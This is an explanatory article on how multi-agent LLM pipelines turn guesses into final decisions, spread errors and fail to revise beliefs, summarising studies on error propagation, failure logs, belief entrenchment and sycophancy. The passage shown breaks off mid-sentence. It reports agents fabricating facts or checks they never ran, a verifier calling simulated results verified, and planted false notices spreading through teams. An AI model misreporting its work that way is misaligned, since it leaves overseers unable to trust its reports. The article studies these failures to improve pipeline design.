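# Revisable and final decisions in multi-agent LLM pipelines

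## What makes a decision in an agent pipeline revisable or final?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text. Engineers turn such a model into an agent by running it in a loop in which it writes its next step, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and continues. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use "agent" only for systems that carry out multi-step plans and change things outside themselves along the way, for example by writing files or sending messages, which excludes a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

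Developers often divide a long task among several agents. In a pipeline, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and an orchestrator (itself an agent, or an ordinary program) assigns the work and decides when to stop. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* that a downstream agent often works from a summary, plan or other document that an earlier agent wrote, and never sees the full record behind it. This saves a lot of repeated reading, but if a summary leaves out a doubt, the agents that act on the summary may never learn of it.

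### A team of agents diagnoses an outage

Suppose an online shop stops taking orders, and four agents respond. A triage agent looks at the first alerts and names a likely cause. An investigator reads the logs, a repair agent acts on the diagnosis, and a reporter writes to customers. The alerts show requests timing out somewhere along a path that includes both the database and the network. The triage agent gives the database a probability of 0.7 and the network 0.3, and names the database as the likely cause.

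That first guess is sensible, but if the probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong three times in ten. Outages are hard to diagnose on a first guess because the symptoms of a fault often appear far from its source, as Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*. They ran six language models through 48,000 simulated failures of cloud systems and sorted the reasoning errors into sixteen recurring kinds. They deliberately tested single agents, so these errors arise before any handoff between agents can compound them.

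Researchers have seen agents in such systems settle on a conclusion too early. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that diagnose faults, describes some that inspect one abnormal service, adopt a plausible explanation and stop before checking alternatives. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, cites controlled evaluations in which the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis included fixing on a single hypothesis and failing to revise a claim that new evidence contradicts. These habits may not cause the errors, since confusing incidents may well produce both. Still, diagnosis requires revision. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes it as non-monotonic, meaning that new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion as well as add to it.

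### How a guess becomes final by accident

A decision is final when later steps cannot reopen it. It is revisable when it carries its alternatives, its reasons and a condition for reopening. The triage agent could write:

> Order requests are timing out. The probability that the database is the cause is 0.7, and the probability that it is the network is 0.3. Nobody has checked for packet loss yet. This diagnosis should be reopened if the database answers local queries at normal speed.

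Or it could write:

> The database is down. Find out why.

An investigator with the second message will read the database logs, which are likely to contain something odd during an outage. With the first message, it also knows what else to check and what would count against the leading theory. It still needs a way to send the question back, either directly or through the orchestrator, because a careful note is of little use if the pipeline only runs forwards.

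Some arithmetic shows what the short message costs. Say the investigator finds a pattern of dropped connections that is four times as likely if the network is at fault as if the database is. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by that factor:

(0.3 / 0.7) × 4 ≈ 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 give the network a probability of about 0.63, so the diagnosis should change. Any evidence that favours the network by more than 7 to 3 would be enough to change it. But an investigator that treats the short message as certain starts with a probability of 1 for the database and 0 for the network, and multiplying 0 by four still gives 0. The diagnosis became final because the message named only one cause, although the triage agent never chose to make it final.

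Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give a general account of how agents lose information about uncertainty when they pass on decisions. Before it acts, an agent may find several options plausible, but the tool call, search query or answer it passes on records only the option it selected. Downstream agents therefore can't tell a near-tie from a confident decision. They use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where the next agent trusts a shaky judgment too much because it arrives in a tidy format.

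A real investigator is not a Bayesian calculator and might think of the network unprompted. The paper allows for this, since a downstream agent can always form a fresh estimate of how risky its input is. But the downstream agent cannot recover the first agent's doubt or learn how thin the evidence was when that agent chose, so it has to rediscover the network by chance.

Adding a number, as in "database (0.7)", would help only a little. The investigator would learn that there is some doubt, but not whether the missing 0.3 belongs to the network, a full disk or an expired certificate. A later paper, *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presents a handoff that keeps the alternatives as a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed piece of the model's internal state. The receiving side adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. The list can also reserve some probability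 for answers that nobody named, whereas the triage agent's 0.7 and 0.3 leave none for them.

They tested the method with two models on four sets of questions, and it gave better answers than four other ways of tracking uncertainty in all eight combinations. On one set of yes/no questions, for example, it scored 0.83 and the next best method scored 0.79. These were small models answering quiz-like questions, which is very different from handling a live outage. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which a developer who rents a model over the internet usually lacks.

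For most teams, the practical option is a ranked list in plain words. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a system in which several analysts, each a language model in a separate session, contribute to a ranking of possible causes that includes the chain of events behind each. This design did better than a single agent, but the test covered only twelve incidents from one company's code.

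Handoffs can also have the opposite effect and weaken binding requirements. Sun and colleagues studied requirements that should bind every later agent, such as getting approval before anything goes out. After a summary or two, the requirement was often still in the text, but only as a remark that the next agent could ignore. A pipeline can therefore start treating a guess as settled or a rule as optional without any agent deciding that it should.

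### Retries, delays, hedges and votes

Revision differs from several common techniques that resemble it because it reopens one choice and keeps the work that did not depend on that choice. In a retry, the agent attempts the same choice again without changing the diagnosis behind it, as when the repair agent restarts the database a second time after the first restart fails. Reflexion, a well-known method from 2023, is a less clear case. As Zhai and colleagues describe it, the agent criticises its own output after finishing the task and then tries again. It may well reach a different diagnosis the second time, but only by redoing the whole task.

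The triage agent could also wait for packet-loss figures before naming a cause. Postponing the decision avoids having to revise it, but delays the diagnosis. Buß and Schlangen (2011), in *DIUM*, discuss this tradeoff for spoken dialogue systems, where a program's guess about a word can change as it hears more of the sentence. To avoid most such changes, a system must hold back its guesses for roughly 800 milliseconds. That would make it slower than ordinary systems, which commonly wait for about 700 milliseconds of silence. No fixed delay is always long enough, since a later word can in principle overturn the reading of a much earlier one. Waiting during an outage presents the same difficulty over a longer period, and the shop loses orders in the meantime.

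Hedging means acting on several hypotheses at once. For example, the orchestrator might have one agent bring up a standby database while another reroutes traffic around the suspect part of the network. This avoids committing the team to either diagnosis, but it requires two repairs, and the team may not be able to tell afterwards which one worked.

Voting may improve a decision without making it revisable, though people easily mistake it for a safeguard. Suppose five triage agents vote four to one for the database. If the orchestrator passes on only the winner, later agents receive no record of the dissenting vote, and the choice is as final as it would have been without a vote.

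Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent about ten times on each of 100 questions and analysed 94 of the questions closely. On 21 of the 94, at least six in ten runs gave the same answer but at most a fifth were right, so a majority vote would have chosen a wrong answer on all 21. The runs all came from one model, released in 2024, and a panel of different models might share fewer mistakes. But the result fits Mehta and Datta's distinction between settling on an answer and being correct. They use "premature commitment" only for early settling that prevents useful revision, which can happen as easily in a unanimous panel as in a single agent.

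An orchestrator can use several agents' opinions while keeping the decision revisable. *Position: Agentic AI Orchestration Should Be Bayes-Consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the orchestrator hold a probability for each hypothesis and update it by treating every agent's message as evidence. The orchestrator would then hold the 0.7 and 0.3 and could revise them until it acts. The paper concedes that repeated calls can yield correlated evidence, so answers from five copies of one model should not count as five independent pieces of evidence. It is a position paper with worked sketches and does not show that the scheme beats a simpler one in practice.

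### Withdrawing a belief and undoing its effects

Suppose the investigator has found the dropped connections and the orchestrator accepts that the network is to blame. Which of its earlier decisions can the orchestrator still reverse?

Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's epistemic state from its world state. The epistemic state is what the agent holds in its context (the text that the model reads before each step) and in its notes, including beliefs, plans and drafts. The world state is what the agent has changed outside itself. A program can always restore the epistemic state, since it is only data, by cutting the context back to the point before the mistake. It can restore the world state only in part. If the repair agent has switched the shop to a standby database, it can probably switch back. If the reporter has emailed customers that the database failed, it can only send a correction.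 Some actions, such as a payment that has settled, may allow no remedy, so how far each kind of action can be undone matters a great deal when deciding which choices to delay. Zhai and colleagues write that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility," and a more capable model does not remove that limit.

"Always" needs a qualification, because their model describes a single agent with a single context. In the outage team, the diagnosis has spread by the time anyone doubts it. It appears in the investigator's notes, the repair plan depends on it, and the reporter repeats it in the next draft. Each copy is easy to delete, but someone has to know where the copies are. An older branch of AI called truth maintenance took on this kind of bookkeeping.

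*Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (Kennington, Lison and Schlangen, 2025) calls the processing of current language models "inherently monotonic", because a model adds to its text and has no built-in operation for taking something back. An agent can write that its earlier diagnosis was wrong, but the old sentence remains in the context, and the model reads both at every later step. Only the surrounding software can remove the old sentence, so whether a belief is revisable depends on that software as well as on the model.

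### Two earlier answers

Pipelines had this problem long before they used language models. In the 2000s, a program for analysing text might first mark the names in a sentence, then work out its grammar, then decide who did what to whom, with each stage passing only its single best analysis to the next. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) treated the whole pipeline as one probability model and passed on random samples of each stage's analyses. If a stage gave one reading a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, about 30 of every 100 samples would carry the second reading forward, and later stages could still favour it. They reported gains on two language tasks. Their method keeps alternatives available but cannot retract a decision, because every sample runs from start to finish before the system chooses among them.

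In incremental dialogue systems, modules pass on results that they may later have to revise. In the standard example from Schlangen and Skantze (2009), *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing*, a speech recogniser outputs "four", then changes it to "forty" after processing more audio. By then, other modules may have started work on "four". Each unit of information in the model therefore carries a confidence score, links to the units it rests on, and a mark showing whether its producer has committed to it. *Middleware for Incremental Processing in Conversational Agents* (Schlangen, Baumann and colleagues, 2010) reduces the traffic between modules to three events. A module can add a unit, revoke it, or commit to it, which guarantees that the module will never revoke it. When a module revokes "four", every downstream module follows the links and withdraws whatever it had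 built on that word.

The distinction between using a result and committing to it carries over best to agents. In Schlangen and Skantze's system, which took down dictated numbers, the recogniser committed to its words only after two seconds of silence, but later modules began working on each word as soon as it arrived. An investigator could likewise start on the database at once, without anyone declaring the diagnosis final.

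Saying something aloud also commits the system to the interpretation behind the remark, even if the recogniser was not ready to commit. If that interpretation is later revoked, the user has already heard a remark based on it. Buß and Schlangen built a dialogue manager to handle this case. In their example, a travel system highlights Hamburg on the screen, detects that it misheard, removes the highlight and apologises. They considered having it remove the highlight without comment, but noted that a system that returns to its earlier state with no record of the mistake cannot follow a user who mentions it. Similarly, if the orchestrator rolled a reporter agent's context back to before the database email, the agent would not understand a customer's reply to that email.

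## How does an early mistake spread when no agent revises it?

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the result. If the steps fail independently, all ten succeed with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The pipeline therefore fails about four times in ten, even though each step looks reliable. With twenty steps, it fails nearly two times in three.

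Independence means that a failure at one step does not change the odds of failure at any other. Agents that share context break this assumption. If the triage agent wrongly blames the database, the investigator starts in the wrong place and the repair agent will probably repair the wrong thing, so failures cluster in the same runs. This clustering can raise the share of runs that succeed at every step. If each step succeeds 95% of the time on average but all the failures fall in the same runs, 95% of runs succeed and the rest fail at every step. If no run contains more than one failure, only half of the runs succeed. A 95% success rate per step is compatible with any overall success rate from 50% to 95%, so the 0.60 figure is only an illustration.

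The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a later agent will catch and correct an error. How far a mistake spreads depends on how often later agents adopt it and how often they drop it.

### How a guess comes to look confirmed

In the outage team, the triage agent writes that the database is down. The investigator assumes this is true, searches the database logs and finds slow queries, which a faulty network can also cause. It reports that the slow queries confirm the database fault. The repair agent now has two messages that identify the database as the cause, so it restarts the database. The reporter sees a diagnosis, a confirmation and a repair record, and tells customers that the database failed. All four agents now agree on the basis of one guess and one ambiguous observation.

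*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case of this kind in a sequential pipeline that had to estimate a probability. The later stages settled on a confident number without checking whether the evidence from the earlier stages had any substance.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this process mathematically, adapting methods from the study of epidemics to follow one false claim through a team of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion depends on it. Under this definition, the repair agent's restart counts as adoption even if the agent never mentions the diagnosis.

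Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. Then:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏_j (1 − β · s_j(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it to one reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. The square bracket gives the chance that at least one attempt to pass on the claim succeeds. With β at 0.5, a reader adopts the claim with probability 0.5 after hearing it from one agent, and with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, after hearing it from three. The formula counts three messages as three separate attempts even if they all repeat the same source. Agents may actually behave this way, although it would be a bad way to weigh evidence.

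While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that their number will grow if β · ρ(A) is greater than δ. Here A is the table of who reads whom, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly messages feed back through the team. It is 4 for five agents who all read one another, and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. For a one-way chain, the simplest kind of pipeline, it is 0 because nothing an agent writes comes back to it. A chain therefore never meets the condition for growth, although an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. The chance that it does depends on β, which Xie and colleagues estimated by planting a random codeword in teams of five agents and counting the outputs that contained it. For the one-way chain, they estimated β at 0.92 and δ at 0.005. If each agent reads only the one before it and has one chance to adopt, a claim would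 survive the outage team's three handoffs with probability 0.92³, or about 0.78.

When all five agents read one another, β was only 0.37, but an agent would still pick up the codeword with probability 0.84 if the other four held it. These estimates measure copying more than persuasion, since an agent has no reason to doubt a random codeword.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningful item, a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. They gave it to the first agent, or the hub, in six popular frameworks. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89% had in the sixth. The teams included reviewers, but they did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

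How far a notice spread depended heavily on where it was planted. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a notice planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. A mistaken orchestrator would therefore do far more harm to the outage team than a mistaken reporter.

Ordinary mistakes probably spread at lower rates than these. The notice was in an agent's system instructions, which developers write and models learn to follow, so the agent had little reason to question it. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result, although it did so in 47% of runs for one combination of framework and task. Similar claims presented as company policy reached it in at least 85% of runs in most settings. The rate for a triage agent's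 diagnosis is probably between the two, because the diagnosis arrives as an ordinary message but comes from the agent whose job is to make diagnoses.

Xie and colleagues also counted how many rounds of contaminated work had built up before a correction arrived. The average was 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 at step 6. They call the growing resistance to correction "consensus inertia", but their count measures only how much cleanup a correction needs, not whether it fails. How much work a late correction must undo depends on what the agents built on the claim. A later section examines this with dependency graphs.

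### When later agents correct the error

In other experiments, errors shrank as they moved along a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) had agents write and then rewrite answers on ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last. The study also traced individual claims from one agent to the next. About 35% of the traced claims were corrected, 21% were errors that survived, and only 7% were errors that grew worse.

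Part of that fall may reflect differences between the models, since each held a fixed place in the chain in the main runs. When the researchers varied the order, chains ending with LLaMA-3-70B scored about 0.27 and chains ending with GPT-5.3 about 0.33. Still, GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when it wrote first, so it seems to have benefited from reading earlier drafts.

Each agent in that experiment saw the original question as well as the earlier answers, and was supposed to improve the answer. The outage team may lack both advantages. An investigator that receives only "The database is down. Find out why" has neither the original alerts nor a reason to check the diagnosis.

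Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much an error's effect depends on whether the other agents have clean information. They ran the same questions through the same teams with and without a planted error. When the error was in the shared input that every agent read, accuracy averaged over six team designs fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the language model. When only one agent received the error, it fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy on clean questions but still lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents shared an error.

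This helps explain why the other two experiments had conflicting results. A mistake held by one agent is often harmless if the others can see the original evidence. A wrong diagnosis from the triage agent starts as one agent's mistake, but it becomes a shared error if the orchestrator copies it into every agent's instructions. The effect of a shared error also depends on the team's design. With one of the models, accuracy dropped from 0.38 to 0.08 in a team whose agents all exchanged messages, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in a team built around feedback.

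Yu and colleagues then tried to predict the spread of an error from the behaviour of each agent. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), compares a clean run with a run that contains a planted error. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant content. REPA uses these scores to estimate how upstream changes combine in each agent's input, and how much of the change in that input carries over to the agent's output.

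A simplified example with a single score shows how the estimates combine. If the investigator passes on 0.8 of any change in its input and the repair agent passes on 0.5, an error in the diagnosis reaches the repair plan at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of its original size. If the repair agent also reads the diagnosis directly and that route adds another 0.3, the total is 0.7. REPA does the same calculation with all four scores at once, using matrices instead of single numbers, and adds up every route from the error to the final output.

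REPA's predictions ranked the experimental conditions well. Their rank correlation with the measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order, compared with 0.47 for a regression that related the planted error directly to the final output and ignored the steps between. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of an effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. It looks more useful for comparing two team designs than for predicting how much an error will harm either one.

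Even the rankings warrant caution. The scoring model received notes on the planted error, which may have influenced its scores despite instructions not to treat the notes as evidence. All three language models came from the Qwen family, and the main tests used questions about Wikipedia articles.

A related calculation can locate a fault. Yu and colleagues disabled agents in six teams, then restored one agent per team. Restoring the agent that REPA selected raised accuracy from about 0.17 to 0.31, close to the 0.32 of an intact team. This worked better than restoring the agent whose behaviour had changed most, because an agent's behaviour can change a lot when it is only passing on a fault from upstream.

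### Ninety-five runs that failed

Experiments with planted errors show how mistakes spread, but not where they come from in ordinary work. Researchers look for the sources by reading logs of failed runs, and two public collections from 2025 contain many such logs.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a list of fourteen failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. The modes include repeating steps, ignoring another agent's input and approving a wrong answer. The researchers developed the list from 150 logs, and their full collection holds more than 1,600 labelled logs from seven frameworks. A second collection, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators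 marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Such labels leave out much of what a designer needs to know. A verifier that approves a wrong answer may have accepted an invented fact, repeated another agent's bad reasoning, or checked the solution to the wrong task, and each needs a different remedy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces each error through the logs from its origin to the failure.

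The study covers 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from the MAST collection. The tasks were mostly research questions, with some programming. For each run, a separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the full log and applied a 38-field protocol written for the study. It looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It also recorded where agents reused the faulty information, whether anything in the log contradicted it, whether any agent noticed, and what that agent did. Claude had to cite a place in the log for every step it named so that readers could check it.

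Faults in the Who&When runs began early, at a median of 18% of the way through, or just before step 6 of a 30-step run. The median gap between a fault's origin and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs, the fault began before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the decisive step acted on it.

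Most faults were also ones that revision could in principle address. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it had never performed. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation, and these errors tended to spread further than fabrications before they became apparent.

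In most of the 95 runs, the agents carried forward a single recorded fault; the annotator found a second, independent fault in only 34. The opening arithmetic instead assumes that each step can introduce a new, independent fault.

In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, the evidence was already in the log when the error first appeared. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, they had it in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on, so the evidence went unused in 88% of the 68 runs. In one run, a verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

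Agents seldom reject evidence openly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 kinds of failure, and refusal to revise is among the rarest. A designer who searches the logs for arguments between agents would therefore miss most of the runs in which an agent silently ignored the evidence.

Noticing a problem did not lead to a full repair. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, or 31%. There was some response in 34 runs, usually another attempt or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty information, and none removed all of it. Wang and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which a new plan changes the next action but keeps the belief that caused the problem, so the same loop returns in another form.

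The outage team could easily keep changing its plan without revising its diagnosis. The repair agent restarts the database, but orders do not resume. The orchestrator detects the lack of progress and tells the agent to switch to the standby database. When that fails too, it orders a restore from backup. The orchestrator may appear to be adapting because it has revised its plan twice, but all three plans are based on the diagnosis that the database is at fault. It has to reopen that diagnosis to escape the loop.

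Restoring an earlier state would not always help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agents would have repeated it after the restore.

Xie and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting errors and repairing them when they tested a filter against planted falsehoods. The filter checks each claim in a message and sends back those that contradict established facts. In its strictest form, it kept the falsehood out of the final result in 94% of runs. When they kept the checks but removed the step that blocked or sent back bad claims, the figure fell to 3%, about the same as with no filter.

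### How far to trust the 95 runs

The finding that no response fully removed an error is limited by how Wang and colleagues selected faults. They studied only failed runs, and in each they traced a fault that had led to the failure, so a fault that an agent had completely repaired would not have qualified. Their checks did find some successful repairs. In 11 runs, they placed the origin of the failure later than the step human annotators had marked, and in most of these the agents had fixed the marked error before a different one caused the failure. The study therefore describes failed recovery but cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover.

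The same problem affects the ignored evidence, since nobody applied the protocol to successful runs for comparison. That comparison matters because, in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, one model repeated steps in more than half of its failed runs and more than half of its successful ones. A habit that looks like the cause of failure may therefore be a normal part of investigation.

The annotation is uncertain. No human checked a sample of Claude's records, although the step it marked as the origin fell within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that language-model judges given identical inputs can disagree about the finer causes of a failure. The sample was also not random, since it consisted of 20 pilot logs chosen to vary in length and the batches that the researchers finished within their budget.

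Some of the failures also had another cause. In 55% of the annotated runs from one system, Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the software around the agents then supplied a final answer that no agent had written. An agent in such a run may have held a false belief, but it also had no later chance to correct it.

Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards would have caught each error. They estimated that an independent judge reading the neglected evidence would have caught the error in 74% of the runs. They did not rerun any task with such a judge, so this figure is an informed guess. Replaying runs can test such guesses. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a system whose developers trained it on runs labelled by planting faults and by replaying a run with something changed.

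The logs also don't show why agents didn't use the evidence. In the 41 runs where agents never mentioned it, they may have overlooked it, or noticed it but given it too little weight. Distinguishing between these explanations requires controlled tests in which a single model is given the contradicting evidence directly.

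## Do language models change their minds when the evidence changes?

To judge whether a model revises too little or too much, we need a standard for the right amount. Bayes' rule supplies one. Suppose the investigator is about to look for a pattern of dropped connections that accompanies 80% of network faults and 20% of database faults. With the database at 0.7 and the network at 0.3, the chance of finding the pattern is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.38. As in the earlier calculation, finding it would cut the database's probability to about 0.37. Not finding it would raise that probability to 0.56 / 0.62, about 0.90. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is:

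0.38 × 0.37 + 0.62 × 0.90 ≈ 0.70

The test will change the investigator's belief, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out, so its expected belief after the test equals its current belief. If it could expect to become more confident in the database, it would already have reason to be more confident now. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it holds for any rational reasoner.

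### Growing more certain without new evidence

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test models even on questions that have no known answer. They recorded how strongly a model believed a claim before and after each step of its reasoning, repeated this over many questions, and fitted a straight line to the results:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

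The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should average zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that the higher a belief starts, the more it tends to rise, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that strong beliefs tend to weaken, as they would in a reasoner that over-reacts to what it has just read.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts of real events, disputed opinions from a web forum, and decisions about which papers a conference should accept. Another model rated the belief expressed in each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then scored how much a belief's change depended on its starting value, where a positive score means that higher beliefs tended to gain more than lower ones. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject,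 and averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains 0.04 more in a single step than one that starts at 0.5, and these differences can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to question their first view made almost no difference overall, as the average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it.

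In forecasting, the combinations with larger scores also made worse predictions, which suggests that the extra confidence was often unjustified. He and colleagues could not show the same link for the conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. A positive score alone is not evidence of a fault, because a model whose first guesses are too cautious should grow more confident as it thinks.

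The models in this study reasoned over the information they already had and were not asked to look for more evidence. The result therefore applies best to an orchestrator that reconsiders the diagnosis without reading more logs. If it behaves like these models, it will tend to become more confident in the diagnosis it already had.

### When the right answer is in front of the model

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran controlled tests in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* to separate some of the possible reasons why agents ignore contradicting evidence. They asked four models hard research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a public benchmark, without giving them any sources, and kept the wrong answers. Then they asked again, with passages containing the right answer. In some conversations they first replayed the model's own wrong answer, either as a flat statement or as a tentative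 guess. In others, a user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same passages and no earlier answer.

| Model | Model's own wrong answer, stated flatly | User insists on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 |
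| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Gemma and Qwen3.5 corrected themselves almost as well as if they had never made the mistake. Nemotron often did not. It repeated the wrong answer in 7.5% of responses when the earlier answer was hedged, 27.5% when it was stated without hedging, and 49.1% when the user insisted. For a model like this, "The database is down" is much riskier to hand off than "The database is probably down", even if the investigator then reads the right logs.

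When the user insisted, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it repeated the error. Some of those refusals may only be refusals to confirm, since the user had asked for confirmation. The experiment changed the speaker, the wording and the request at once, so it can't isolate the effect of social pressure.

These passages were also unusually strong evidence, because they contained the right answer word for word. The earlier claim had more influence when the passages were on topic but lacked the answer. Gemma had sensibly declined to answer 383 questions from such passages, but after a flat statement of its earlier wrong answer, it adopted that answer on 160 of them. A live outage is closer to this case, since the cause is seldom explicit in the logs.

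Pagadala and colleagues then let Nemotron and Qwen3.5 run their own searches on about 25 questions each. Even when the researchers placed a page with the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with supplying an irrelevant passage. Yet in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. An orchestrator that only tells the investigator where to find the network logs may therefore get no correction. It would do better to paste in the relevant lines, and it still has to make sure that the investigator stops and reports.

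Seeing its own earlier answer can be enough to make a model stick to it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a second, fictitious model, and hid the first answer in half of the conditions. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Part of the higher figure is random variation between runs, but seeing the first answer clearly made the model less likely to change it. To get an independent second opinion, an orchestrator should probably ask an agent that has not seen the first answer.

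The model made the opposite error in the same experiment. When the advice contradicted its answer, its confidence fell more than Bayes' rule justifies, given how accurate the researchers had said the adviser was. Advice that agreed with its answer did not cause a comparable overreaction.

### Reacting too strongly to new results

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found over-reaction when data arrived a little at a time. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to search for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. Each model chose a small batch of experiments, read the results and chose again, for ten rounds. A separate model read the searching model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the searching model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination.

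Besides a corrected Martingale Score, Akke and colleagues measured excess movement, which compares how much beliefs change with how much uncertainty falls. One measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which for the outage team is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²), or 0.42. After the test for dropped connections, it would average 0.285, a drop of 0.135. The sum of the squared changes in the two probabilities also averages 0.135. These averages are equal for any rational reasoner, so a model whose beliefs move more than this on average is changing them more than the reduction in uncertainty justifies.

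All five models changed their beliefs too much on every dataset where the researchers could measure beliefs. They did so even when the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words, such as car makes and birds. The first update was roughly three times as large as the later ones, as if the first few results had erased most of the model's prior beliefs.

Measurement error can also produce this pattern. If a judge rates a belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have swung back. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational reasoner with noisy ratings and got a Martingale Score of −0.035. After a correction that uses the rating from one step earlier, its score was 0.002, close to the true value of zero. The models still over-reacted after the correction. This kind of noise lowers scores, so it cannot explain the positive scores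 that He and colleagues found, and may have made those scores too small.

Despite these large swings, the models searched narrowly. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces but kept choosing experiments similar to those already in their context. When the researchers removed past results from the prompt and made them available only through a statistical tool, the models searched more widely but did not reliably find better candidates. An investigator with the same habits might abandon the network theory after one odd database entry, then keep reading database entries instead of checking other evidence.

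### What a change of answer can hide

Inside a team of agents, the new information is often just another agent's disagreement. The closest research is on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to its user. Researchers usually measure it with a flip rate, the share of answers that change after the user pushes back. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that the flip rate does not distinguish correcting a mistake from abandoning a right answer. They ran about 760,000 replays with eleven commercial models and compared each conversation containing a challenge with the same conversation with the challenge removed.

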